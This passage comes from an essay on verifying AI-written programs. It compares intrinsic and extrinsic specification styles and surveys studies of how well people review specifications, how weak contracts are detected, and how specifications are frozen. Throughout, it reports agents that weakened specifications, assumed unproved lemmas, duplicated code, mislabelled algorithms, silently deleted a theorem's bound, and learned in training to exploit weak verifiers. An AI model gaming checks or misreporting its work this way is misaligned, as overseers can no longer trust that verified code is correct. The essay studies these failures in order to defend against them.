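  sort: (arr:array a) -> (len:size) -> (ord:total_order a) ->
        requires length arr == len
        ensures  sorted ord s' /\ permutation s s'
}
```

F* accepts a sorting routine as an instance of `array_sort` only if the routine meets this contract. The interface works for any element type `a` with an ordering `ord`, whereas the original contracts covered only integers.

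An agent running GPT-5.5 then implemented all four algorithms against a fuller version of the interface that also limits the number of comparisons. The reviewer reads the interface once, then only a short declaration for each algorithm, which includes its comparison limit. F*'s *Rubrics as Templates* develops a shared interface in the same way for the search trees in AutoCLRS, which also had separate specifications at first.

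This saving doesn't depend on the intrinsic style. In Lean, one could define the property once and prove a separate theorem for each function:

```
def IsSort (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ Permutation xs (f xs)

theorem mergeSort_ok : IsSort mergeSort := ...
theorem heapSort_ok  : IsSort heapSort  := ...
```

Either way, someone has to design the common specification, and the agents didn't do so unprompted. Swamy thinks in hindsight that it might have been better to settle the specifications with the agents before letting them write the code and proofs.

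### Spiwack's SAT solver

In an experiment published in September 2026, Spiwack started by writing the specifications and a few types himself in Rocq, and left nearly all the code and every proof to an agent. The program was a small SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. Given "`a` or `b`, and not `a`", it should answer that `a` is false and `b` is true.

The solver's own specification is simple, but proving it required an invariant of about 50 lines. Spiwack's first version of the invariant was wrong and incomplete, and the agent spent a long time on proofs that couldn't succeed. If Rocq accepts the final theorem, a later reviewer can skip both the invariant and the proof, because a badly chosen invariant can't make the theorem false.

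The agent's proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and Spiwack no longer knows what is in it. He had to watch the agent closely because it altered his specifications, bypassed his abstractions and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. It once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a refactoring was correct.

He guesses, from how quickly he used up his weekly token allowance, that generating the proofs took about 100 times as many tokens as generating the code. He also thinks that writing the program by hand without proofs would have been faster than using the agent, but that writing both by hand would have taken considerably longer. These estimates come from one small project by one expert, and could be quite different for another program or a newer agent.

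Spiwack found it very hard to notice a changed statement among thousands of lines of changed proofs. He recommends keeping the statements that matter visually separate, with at most trivial proofs, though he hadn't done so himself. For the extrinsic quicksort, a file of this kind could contain:

```
let sort_is_sorted (xs:list int)
  : Lemma (sorted (sort xs))
  = sort_correct xs

let sort_keeps_members (xs:list int) (i:int)
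  : Lemma (mem i xs = mem i (sort xs))
  = sort_correct xs
```

Most of the proof is in the lemma `sort_correct`, in another file. If an agent weakens that lemma too much, these short proofs fail. If it edits this file, the change is easy to see. The reviewer still has to check the definitions of `sort`, `sorted` and `mem`, since redefining one would change what the statements mean. Lean's `comparator` tool automates much of this protection.

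### What the specification leaves out

Even a complete specification of a program's results doesn't determine how the program computes them. In the version of `array_sort` that limits comparisons, insertion sort and quicksort have the same worst-case limit, `n * (n - 1) / 2`, and therefore the same type. F*'s developers have seen agents write insertion sort and call it quicksort, and the only remedy they offer is ordinary code review.

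The difference matters because quicksort usually needs far fewer comparisons than its worst case. On 1,000 elements, the limit is 499,500. If the elements are in random order, quicksort needs roughly 11,000 and insertion sort about 250,000.

The interface doesn't limit memory use either. A programmer can add such limits to a specification, as AutoCLRS does for step counts, but a reviewer must then read those too. Running the program is a simpler way to check its actual speed. For example, F* describes developers who measured the performance of the generated C code when agents made the 253-commit change to F* code.

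Some code has no useful specification. Spiwack's solver needs a command-line interface and an input parser, and he found that neither really had a useful specification. A reviewer has to read or test those parts as they would in any other program.

### How well do people read specifications?

The promise also assumes that people can tell a right specification from a wrong one. The best recent test of this is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a language model. Participants were to assume that the code was right and decide whether the postcondition correctly described it. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result.

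Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect postcondition did not remove duplicates from the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right answer is `[1]`, but the postcondition compared it with `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of those who saw this version rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct one.

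Vericoding would need a stronger specification than either of these. The correct version requires the result to be sorted, free of duplicates and drawn from both lists, so a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. That function also satisfies the incorrect version. Kaufman and colleagues asked separately how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the postcondition could detect. Weak specifications are the greater danger in verification because they make the proof easier, while a specification that rejects correct results will often make it fail.

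Explanations in English didn't help overall. Participants were less accurate with comments that left out part of the postcondition than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment. An agent's summary of its own specification is therefore a poor substitute for reading the specification. In a follow-up study, ten people thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They often used a concrete counterexample to confirm that a postcondition was wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong.

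In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found a similar bias towards acceptance with a more difficult notation. Their 62 participants read formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes what must be true throughout a period of time or at some point in it. Each formula constrained a robot's moves in a game of capture the flag, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win.

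Participants in a study by Siu and colleagues correctly judged whether specifications were valid 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Replacing the formula with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described such specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people.

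Older experiments with Z, a specification language based on set theory, are a little more encouraging. Snook (2001), in *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, gave 36 computer science students either a Z specification of a road network or a Java program that implemented it, both without comments. The students described what the text represented and were marked out of 22. The Z group's average was only about 6% lower, although both groups averaged less than half the marks. With 18 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly have been as large as 25%.

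Snook gave the specification and the program the same structure, so the specification wasn't an abstract summary of the code. If a line of specification is about as hard to read as a line of code, a specification saves the reviewer work mainly by being shorter. AutoCLRS would still save a lot of work, though each line of its specification probably takes more thought than an average line of code.

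Experts make mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorem statements that its creators wrote in Lean and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found errors in 11 of them. The audits used Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which are newer than the agents that missed the extra loop in AutoCLRS, so model reviewers may have become more useful.

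Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) asked people whether Lean statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 70 to 75% of 69 difficult cases, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often each reviewer gave each answer.

Human review is still worth doing because it finds errors that proofs miss. In *AuXSpec* (2026), one person with Lean experience checked 300 programming problems that had formal specifications. Of the 14 specification errors found, this review alone caught nine, earlier proof work alone caught two, and both caught the other three. In each of the nine cases, Lean had already accepted a proof that a runnable version of the postcondition matched the formal one. The proof was valid, but both versions were wrong in the same way.

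### Reading the two styles

None of these experiments compared intrinsic with extrinsic specifications, so any claim about how the two styles affect readers is an inference. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test of a related question, comparing two formal notations, but has no results yet. One specification in that test contains a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory.

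The intrinsic style puts the guarantee in the function's type, where a reader is most likely to need it. The type of `sort_intrinsic`, for example, shows that the result is in order and has the right members. There is some evidence that programmers can learn to read such types. In a study of LiquidJava, which adds refinement types to Java, the types helped users find and fix more bugs, and the summary on Researchr describes them as easy to interpret. The study had 30 participants, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *User-Driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java* (2023), and didn't include separate theorems.

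But people may not read a guarantee even when it is visible. In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) tracked the eyes of 22 people, mostly undergraduates, while they summarised TypeScript programs or looked for bugs. Participants didn't look at the lines with declarations more often when those lines included types. These were ordinary types such as `number`, and nobody had asked the participants to audit them, so a reviewer of verified code may well behave differently.

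The body of an intrinsic function is harder to read. In the main case of `sort_intrinsic`, three of the five lines are lemma calls that the compiler will remove, while the plain `sort` contains only the algorithm. To check whether `sort_intrinsic` is quicksort, a reviewer has to look past the lemma calls or read the compiled OCaml.

With `sort`, however, the reader has to find the theorems, since nothing in the function points to `sort_correct`, and then check what each one states. An audit of the AI-written compiler port in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) found 1,091 propositions that had become `True`, which Lean always accepts.

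A meaningful theorem may also be about the wrong function. F*'s *Getting Started* asks an agent to write a function `rev` that reverses a list and to prove that `rev (rev l) == l`. The definition `let rev l = l`, which returns the list unchanged, satisfies this property too. Moving the property into the type of `rev` wouldn't help, because the same definition would satisfy it. The reader needs either the body of `rev` or another fact, such as `rev [1;2;3] == [3;2;1]`.

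Duplicate functions are a greater risk in the extrinsic style. If a project contains two copies of a function, a theorem about one doesn't cover the other, and the deployed program may call the unverified copy. In the intrinsic style, the guarantee is part of the function's type, so a reviewer can see that a copy with a plain type lacks it. The reviewer still has to check which copy the deployed program calls.

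Tools can do much of the searching. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, has a review page that displays each statement from a paper next to its Lean version. The page also shows a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematical notation, written by a model that wasn't given the paper. Reviewers record whether the versions match. Errors still get through, including theorems that assume the claim they should prove.

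A project can also combine the more readable parts of both styles. The wrapper `sort_typed` from the quicksort example calls the plain `sort` and has the full guarantee in its type. If other code calls only the wrapper, a reviewer can read the guarantee in the wrapper's signature and the algorithm in the body of `sort`, which has no proof steps.

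## Which style is harder to satisfy without meeting the intent?

If both styles state the same property, neither is harder to satisfy dishonestly. The type of `sort_typed`, for example, requires the result to be in ascending order and to have the same members as the input. A function that turns `[2; 2; 1]` into `[1; 2]` meets this specification, although it has lost one of the 2s. F*'s textbook acknowledges that the specification is deliberately a little weak. Here is a function that exploits it:

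```
let rec dedup (xs:list int) : list int
  = match xs with
    | x :: y :: rest -> if x = y then dedup (y :: rest)
                        else x :: dedup (y :: rest)
    | _ -> xs

let bad_sort (xs:list int) : list int = dedup (sort xs)
```

Removing adjacent duplicates from a sorted list leaves it sorted and doesn't change which values it contains. With lemmas for these two facts, one can prove `sort_correct` for `bad_sort` or give `bad_sort` the type of `sort_intrinsic`. Because each style can be converted to the other, a function that passes in one also passes in the other.

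The textbook repairs the specification by counting occurrences:

```
let rec count (x:int) (xs:list int) : nat
  = match xs with
    | [] -> 0
    | y :: rest -> (if y = x then 1 else 0) + count x rest

let is_permutation (xs m:list int) =
  forall x. count x xs = count x m
```

The number 2 occurs twice in `[2; 2; 1]` and once in `[1; 2]`, so `bad_sort` now fails. The proof for a correct sort also becomes harder, because the lemma about `partition` must show that `partition` neither loses nor adds copies.

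Even this specification would be too weak for some data. A program that sorts records by date could swap two records with the same date and still meet the specification. For this kind of reason, one of the Dafny tasks in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) requires the right relative order as well as the right number of each element.

A weak property also stays weak when it is translated. Bursuc and colleagues show a Lean theorem about convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. The theorem specifies only the length of the result, and so does the Verus contract that a model derived from it. Code that returns a list of zeros of the right length satisfies both.

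### How much room do specifications leave?

One can look for such gaps without knowing the intent by checking whether a specification allows two different outputs for the same input. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some of them.

To prove that a contract is strong, their tool generates a method that calls the original twice on the same input, and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny hides the original's body from its callers, so the proof can succeed only if the contract determines the result. To prove that a contract is weak, the tool uses *MutDafny* to make small changes to the program. It then looks for a changed program that still verifies but gives a different result from the original on some input.

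One method in the study computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a method that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original method returns 462.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 verified methods and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. That share is not representative, because for one of their two sources a model had been asked to write a deliberately weak specification of each problem. But of the 359 single-method programs labelled strong in that source, they found 252 (70%) to be weak. In the other source, where people had assigned the labels, they found 19 of the 185 contracts labelled strong (10%) to be weak.

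Many of the gaps are large. In a sample of 431 weak contracts, 69% accepted a method that only returned default values.

A weak contract isn't always a mistake. For example, a graph may have several shortest paths, and any of them will do. A strong contract can also be wrong if the one output it allows is not the one the user wanted.

The same test works in F* for either style, as a lemma that mentions no program at all:

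```
val sort_spec_unique (xs m1 m2:list int)
  : Lemma (requires sorted m1 /\ is_permutation xs m1 /\
                    sorted m2 /\ is_permutation xs m2)
          (ensures m1 == m2)
```

If "same members" replaces `is_permutation`, the lemma is false, because `[1; 2]` and `[1; 2; 2]` both qualify as results for `[2; 2; 1]`.

### Where the styles fail differently

The styles differ in how a specification goes wrong within a project and in who is likely to notice. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that once a model writes the contract, verification no longer compares anything with the intended behaviour.

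Suppose a model adds a precondition that no input can meet. Any program then satisfies the contract. In the intrinsic style, a verified function that calls this one will fail to verify, because the precondition can't be proved. In the extrinsic style, the impossible condition is in the theorem and the plain function remains callable, so only someone who tries to use the theorem will notice. The intrinsic style therefore offers some protection in a program whose parts call each other, but none for a single function with no callers, which is what most benchmarks test.

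A precondition can also be merely too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows a model-written contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The precondition excludes characters such as `+`, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase letters, and even for those it requires only that the result be a capital letter, not the matching one. Mutation testing, which counts how many altered programs fail to verify, gave this contract a score of 0.36, compared with 0.94 for one with an exact postcondition for every case. But removing the bad precondition hardly changed the score, so a developer relying on it could easily miss that defect.

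No other proof in a project uses the top-level theorem, so excessive assumptions there can go unnoticed. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, audited proofs they had developed with ChatGPT about a controller for two water tanks. Isabelle accepted the whole project, with no unfinished proofs or added axioms. Yet 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed in substance. The final theorem was supposed to establish four requirements, but it now assumed three of them. Another edit changed `<` to `≤` in the safety requirement, so a tank filled exactly to capacity now counted as safe. Some of the 16 changes were legitimate, such as those that defined a notion the first outline had left open.

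Intrinsic specifications can drift in a similar way through the types they share. For example, the type `table` from the discussion of changing programs is a list of pairs with unique keys. If an agent deletes `unique_keys` from its definition, every function that returns a `table` loses that guarantee, but its signature stays the same. Code that relies on unique keys will stop verifying, but if there is no such code, nothing fails.

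A property can be omitted in either style. In the extrinsic style, F* accepts `app` whether or not anyone states `app_length`. In the intrinsic style, the contract can be missing. *Verified but Vacuous* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved Python problems by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, and 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that mentioned a function or predicate from the specification. These omissions were consistent with the prompt, whose example had no postcondition either. A script can find a missing postcondition in milliseconds because postconditions have a fixed place in the code, but it can't as easily tell which theorems a plain function ought to have.

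Finally, a proof may be about something other than the program that runs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model real bug reports from Python projects. For each report, the model had to fix the project and write a small program, with a proof, that captured the required behaviour. After training, 88% of the small programs verified, but only 73% of the fixes passed the project's hidden tests. The verifier checked only the small programs. The same gap exists when a separate theorem is about a copy of a function instead of the function that runs.

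### Counting every comparison

The case for types is strongest when a specification limits how a program works as well as what it returns. These limits matter because agents often choose an easier program than the one intended. Agents in *Vero* avoided hard-to-verify algorithms by writing simpler ones that met the same specification, and AlgoVeri needed a filter for the same reason.

AutoCLRS originally limited running time with a ghost counter, but the agent that wrote the program also decided where to increase it. If the agent left out some increases, or lowered the counter at the end, the program would still meet the limit.

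F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics* replaces this with an interface that makes the count reliable. In simplified notation, with `count` and `count'` for the counter before and after a call:

```
compare: (x:a) -> (y:a) ->
         ensures result == order x y /\ count' == count + 1

sort:    (a:Type) -> (arr:array a) -> compare ->
         ensures sorted s' /\ permutation s s' /\
                 count' <= count + bound (length s)
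```

The counter's type lets it rise but never fall, so `sort` can't reset it. The element type `a` is abstract, so `sort` has to work for every type and can't apply `<=` to its elements as if they were integers. It can compare two elements only by calling `compare`, and each call adds one to the counter. The specification still needs a mathematical ordering to define `sorted`, but the interface marks that ordering as erased, so it doesn't exist at run time and `sort` can't use it.

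For 1,000 elements, the limits GPT-5.5 proved come to 44,000 comparisons for merge sort and 26,982 for heapsort. Ordinary insertion sort can need 499,500, so an agent couldn't pass it off as either. The agent could still pass off heapsort as merge sort, or use an insertion sort that finds each element's place by binary search. That version makes few comparisons but may move elements hundreds of thousands of times, and the interface doesn't count moves.

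A separate theorem about a plain integer `sort` couldn't replace this interface, because it would describe only the function's results, and two functions with equal results may make very different numbers of comparisons. One could write a second version that counts comparisons and prove that it returns the same results, but the count would apply only to that version.

The F* chapter doesn't test whether agents cheat less with this interface than with an ordinary counter.

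### Theorems the model hasn't seen

The best argument for separate theorems is that a judge can keep some of them secret. The judge would give the model a description and the plain type of `sort`, accept a finished program, and only then ask for a proof that the program preserves the number of copies of each element. A model that submitted `bad_sort` could not prove this, because it is false for that program. Hidden tests work the same way, but a hidden theorem would cover every input.

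A judge can't hide a property that is part of the type, because the model needs the type to write the function. But the judge could demand further lemmas about `sort_intrinsic` too, since F* can unfold its definition. For a Dafny method, the extra property would have to follow from the contract, so a failed proof could mean that the contract is too weak, even if the program is right.

Hidden theorems would have two drawbacks. If the model can't prove one, the program may be wrong, or the proof may just be too hard. The judge could let the model prove that the theorem is false, much as *Vero* accepts proofs that a specification is impossible or that the reference code is wrong. Hiding the theorems also prevents the joint planning that helped in P³, because a model can't choose a program to suit a theorem it hasn't seen.

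Ma and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using hidden assertions while training models to repair Dafny proofs. The model received a correct program without its loop invariants and other annotations, and had to write new ones. The training system then inserted each annotation from a reference proof as an assertion and checked whether the model's own annotations were strong enough to prove it.

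The position of the hidden assertion affected how often programs with meaningless invariants passed. When the system added the assertion as another loop invariant, Dafny could assume it while checking that the loop preserved it, and these programs passed most of the hidden checks. With isolated assertions, their pass rate was about a third as high.

These assertions tested only the proof, since the program was fixed and already correct. Ma and colleagues used no hidden assertions when the model also had to write the program. So the main advantage of hidden theorems, catching a program that meets only the visible specification, is still untested.

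### Small tests for specifications

AutoCLRS used a related method to find weak contracts. RiSE MSR's small proof-oriented tests call a verified function on a concrete input and prove, from its contract alone, that the result is right. The test for insertion sort starts with `[3; 1; 2]` and proves that the array ends up as `[1; 2; 3]`. The proof needs a lemma that no other arrangement of these numbers is sorted.

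Whether the test exposes a weak contract depends on the input. Suppose a contract for sorting an array guarantees order, the same members and the same length, but not the same number of copies of each member. The test on `[3; 1; 2]` would pass, because an array of length three that contains all three members can't repeat any of them. A test on `[2; 2; 1]` would fail, because the contract allows `[1; 1; 2]` as well as the correct output, `[1; 2; 2]`.

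Agents wrote such tests for all of AutoCLRS and found gaps in the contracts of eight algorithms. The contracts of the other 44 seemed precise enough, though small tests can miss gaps.

One gap was in the contract for a hash table, which stores keys in a fixed number of slots. The table's `insert` function returns `true` if it stored the key and `false` if it didn't. The contract described the table correctly in both cases but didn't specify when `insert` could return `false`, so a function that never stored anything and always returned `false` would have met it. The gap showed up in a test that inserted a key into an empty table and still had to allow for failure. After the contract was repaired, the test could prove that the insertion succeeds and that a search then finds the key.

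The contract for Prim's algorithm had a worse gap. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every vertex of a graph. The contract specified little more than the sizes of the output arrays and a few boundary values. A separate lemma was supposed to show that the result was a minimum spanning tree, but its precondition was too strong for anyone to use it. A test on a triangle with edges of weight 1, 2 and 3 couldn't prove that the algorithm chose the two lighter edges. Agents needed several rounds to strengthen the specification and finish the proof.

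AutoCLRS combines contracts with separate lemmas, and each failed in at least one program. The hash table had an incomplete contract, while Prim's algorithm had a weak contract and an unusable lemma. For depth-first search, the agents had proved useful theorems but hadn't connected them to the program's contract. The tests caught all these problems because they used the specification as a caller would.

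An agent that writes both the contract and the test could tailor one to the other, for instance by specifying `sort` only for lists of three elements. RiSE MSR hasn't seen this happen, but suggests having different agents write the contract and the test, and hiding the tests from the agent that writes the proofs. It hasn't tried this yet.

### Faulty references in CLEVER

Another way to judge a model's specification is to compare it with an expert's, but experts' specifications can be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. The model first writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

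Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every CLEVER problem. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications faulty, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80, the fault was a slip in writing Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element" would become "the list is non-empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version, because it is false for the empty list. Moving it into a type wouldn't help, because for the empty list the function would have to return a value of a type that has no values.

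On the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a program for 72 (92.3%) and Claude for 70. But GPT-5.4 also succeeded on 33 of the faulty problems, and Claude on 34. Those proofs were valid, so a benchmark that counted only successful proofs would have recorded the programs as correct. Comparing specifications exposed far more of the faults than trying to prove programs did.

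Scoring a specification by its equivalence to a reference can mark a defensible specification wrong. On the 80 problems with a sound specification, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 over three sets of runs, but could prove only 65 of them equivalent to the reference. In the other 13 cases, the English description allowed more than one reading, and Claude's reading differed from the reference, most often about which inputs the function had to handle.

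It can also mark a bad specification right. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has this form:

```
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
```

The equivalence theorem requires that every program `f` that meets specification `P` also meet `Q`, and vice versa. If no program can meet either, both sides are false for every `f`, so the theorem holds however different `P` and `Q` are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that meets each of them.

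### Models that learn to exploit the verifier

Weak specifications do more damage when a model trains on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever the verifier accepts, even if it doesn't meet the intent.

The average reward of Tan's Dafny model rose sharply during training, but the model learned several shortcuts. The contract for a task about packing cowbells was `result >= 0`, and the model returned 0. The specification for another task, about the area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

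The cowbell program is worse than the farm program because it is wrong. The farm program returns the right answer and might be what a user wants. It is a problem only for training, because the model has learned nothing about writing the algorithm. Tan based the diagnosis on five tasks whose outputs the system had logged, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from each shortcut.

A model that writes its own specifications can pass verification without meeting the intent even more easily. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when they verified. The model learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true, so the researchers added a reward for logically stronger ones. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for the postcondition `true`, the precondition `false`, or changes to the given program. Without this rule,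 a meaningless specification that verifies could earn more reward than a good one that narrowly fails to verify.

These specifications can also end up in later training data. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a set of machine-generated Verus programs had conditions that were always true. It filtered the set by asking a model five times whether each task was trivial and taking the majority answer, which left 67 tasks.

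Ma and colleagues gave their model a fixed specification and made cheating unprofitable. The training system scored each submission by how many proof obligations it met, then applied these rules:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only because the model changed the specification | -1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | -1.5 |
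| Assumes what it should prove | -2 or less |

On one task, the model worked out that no program could meet the contract, and used an escape hatch to make Dafny accept its answer anyway. After the system penalised this, the model considered in its next turn whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. By the end of training, such violations made up at most 0.4% of submissions in the largest model's runs.

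These penalties protect the specification from the model, but they can't strengthen a weak one. Tan's cowbell program, for example, left its contract unchanged and would have earned the top score.

### Freezing the specification

An agent that can edit the whole project can weaken its specification without being trained to, as Spiwack's agent did. Most recent systems therefore freeze the specification and compare it with the original after each attempt. The two styles require freezing slightly different things.

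For an intrinsic function, the frozen part must include the signature and every definition the signature uses, such as `sorted` and `table`. Ma and colleagues compare the contracts clause by clause, along with the types used in them. The comparison ignores formatting but catches a weaker postcondition, a stronger precondition or a missing clause. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* uses Dafny itself for part of this check. The judge's file declares an interface with contracts, and the model's code has to implement that interface, so it inherits the contracts.

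For a separate theorem, the frozen part must include the statement and every definition it depends on. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for formalising mathematics in Lean, records a fingerprint of every existing statement before an agent starts work and rejects the result if any fingerprint has changed. It takes the fingerprints from Lean's internal representation rather than the source text, which is unreliable because Lean code can generate other code.

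*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* freezes the program too. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean and generates the theorem, and the agent may write only the proof. If the translation is correct, the theorem can't be about the wrong function. When the model also has to write the program, the judge can freeze only the function's name and type, and must also check that the deployed software calls the function the theorem is about.

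## How have large AI-written projects used the two styles?

Large projects in both styles have frozen their specifications. *CompCert4Lean*, the AI-written port of a verified C compiler to Lean, froze thousands of theorem statements before agents wrote most of the proofs. In F*, experts have written precise types and had agents change the code that those types specify. None of these projects was also done in the other style, and researchers are more likely to write about large attempts that worked. Their accounts show what agents can do with each style, but not how often agents fail.

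### A compiler proof with a human model

CertiRocq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language to C or WebAssembly. One of its steps gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f (g x)` becomes roughly:

```
let y = g x in
let z = f y in
return z
```

This form is called administrative normal form, or ANF. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved in Rocq that the translation step preserves a program's result. If the source program evaluates to a value, the translated program must evaluate to a corresponding one. Two data values correspond if they have the same constructors throughout. Any two functions count as corresponding, so the whole-program theorem guarantees little about a program that returns a function.

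The proof is extrinsic even in small details. CertiRocq represents a variable as a plain number, and its type allows a variable that refers to nothing. The theorem excludes such programs by assuming that the source program is well formed.

Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to finish an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines, but it stalled. She then told it to adapt the technique from a proof of a related step, which had taken human experts several months. Starting afresh, Claude produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours, compared with 5,294 lines for the human proof. It often worked unattended for hours. Paraskevopoulou chose which case it should tackle next, explained some arguments in ordinary language, reviewed the results and corrected two tactic calls by hand. She didn't record how many hours she spent.

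Claude's first version of the main theorem was too narrow. The proof of the `let` case has to treat the second expression as code that runs after the first, so the theorem must hold for any code that comes next. Claude generalized the theorem after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out. The even-number filter and `listMaxB` needed a more general lemma for a similar reason.

A second, more serious problem involved programs that run forever, which the human proof also covered. The proof's method gives each run a limited number of steps, called fuel, and shows that if the source program runs out, the translated program also runs out on at least as much fuel. This fails for ANF because the translation can shorten a run. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language but only two in the target.

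Claude deleted the fuel bound from the theorem's statement and filled in zero instead of reporting the obstacle. This weakened the theorem, and the change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem, which builds on that statement. A caller can expose a weak contract in the same way.

The finished theorem covered only programs that terminate. In a later blog post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports using models to extend the proof to non-terminating programs and a richer source language. She found GPT-5.4 considerably more effective for this task.

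### CompCert4Lean's end-to-end theorem

CompCert is a C compiler verified in Rocq. Its first verified version took about three person-years. In August and September 2026, one expert directed parallel agents that ported the core of version 3.17 to Lean in about six weeks. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6-astra. The Lean port has 391,963 lines, while the corresponding Rocq files have 149,038.

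In outline, the main theorem is:

```
theorem compile_correct (p : CProgram) (a : AsmProgram) :
  compile p = ok a → BackwardSim (runC p) (runAsm a)
```

`compile` is an ordinary function that returns either an assembly program or an error. `BackwardSim` requires every observable behaviour of the assembly program, such as its output, to match one that the C program allows. If the C program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array, the assembly program may do anything from that point on.

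The theorem applies only when `compile` succeeds. A compiler that always reported an error would satisfy it, so tests are needed to show that the compiler is useful. CompCert4Lean passed all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's suite, and it compiled the database SQLite, which has more than 230,000 lines. The theorem also doesn't cover the parser, assembler or linker.

The proof is structured by compiler pass. For each pass, it defines a relation between the states of the original program and those of the transformed program, and shows that execution preserves this relation. Chaining the results for each pass gives the end-to-end guarantee. This guarantee relates one input to its own output, so in principle it could instead go in the result type of `compile`.

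Keeping the theorems separate suited how the team divided the work. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements in 166 units, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source, and their first audit found the 1,091 statements reduced to `True`. The successful builds had been misleading because the project's main file imported none of the translated modules and so compiled only itself. Auditing and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens.

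The team then froze the statements, and agents proved them in parallel. Of the 4,908 proof obligations in the inventory, 471 remained when the expert stopped the automatic stage, and these were finished in guided sessions. Two cases required repairs to the translation. In one, a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions about the number format. Agents constructed a counterexample, which Lean's kernel checked, and restored the assumptions.

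The expert sent 1,071 messages. Nearly 89% were about coordination, such as assigning proofs or scheduling reviews, and most of the rest were reviews or discussions of technical content. Only three gave technical direction, and an agent later corrected one of them.

CompCert4Lean keeps some local properties with the data. Its memory model contains the stored values, the permissions for each location and the number of the next free block, together with conditions that keep these consistent. An ordinary finite map would have allowed inconsistent entries.

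The register allocator decides where the program keeps its variables. A verified checker tests each allocation, and compilation fails if the checker rejects it. The allocator itself has no correctness proof, so changing its strategy doesn't require a new proof.

### Changing the compiler while keeping the theorem

To see whether agents could improve the compiler, the team gave GPT-6-astra, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 the Lean port and, separately, the original Rocq version. Each model had 24 active hours per version to make the compiled programs run faster. It had to preserve the end-to-end theorem, pass the tests and keep compilation time within limits. These are the reductions in running time relative to the original CompCert, on 29 small programs and ten inputs from the SPEC benchmark suite:

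| Model | Small programs, Rocq | Small programs, Lean | SPEC, Rocq | SPEC, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
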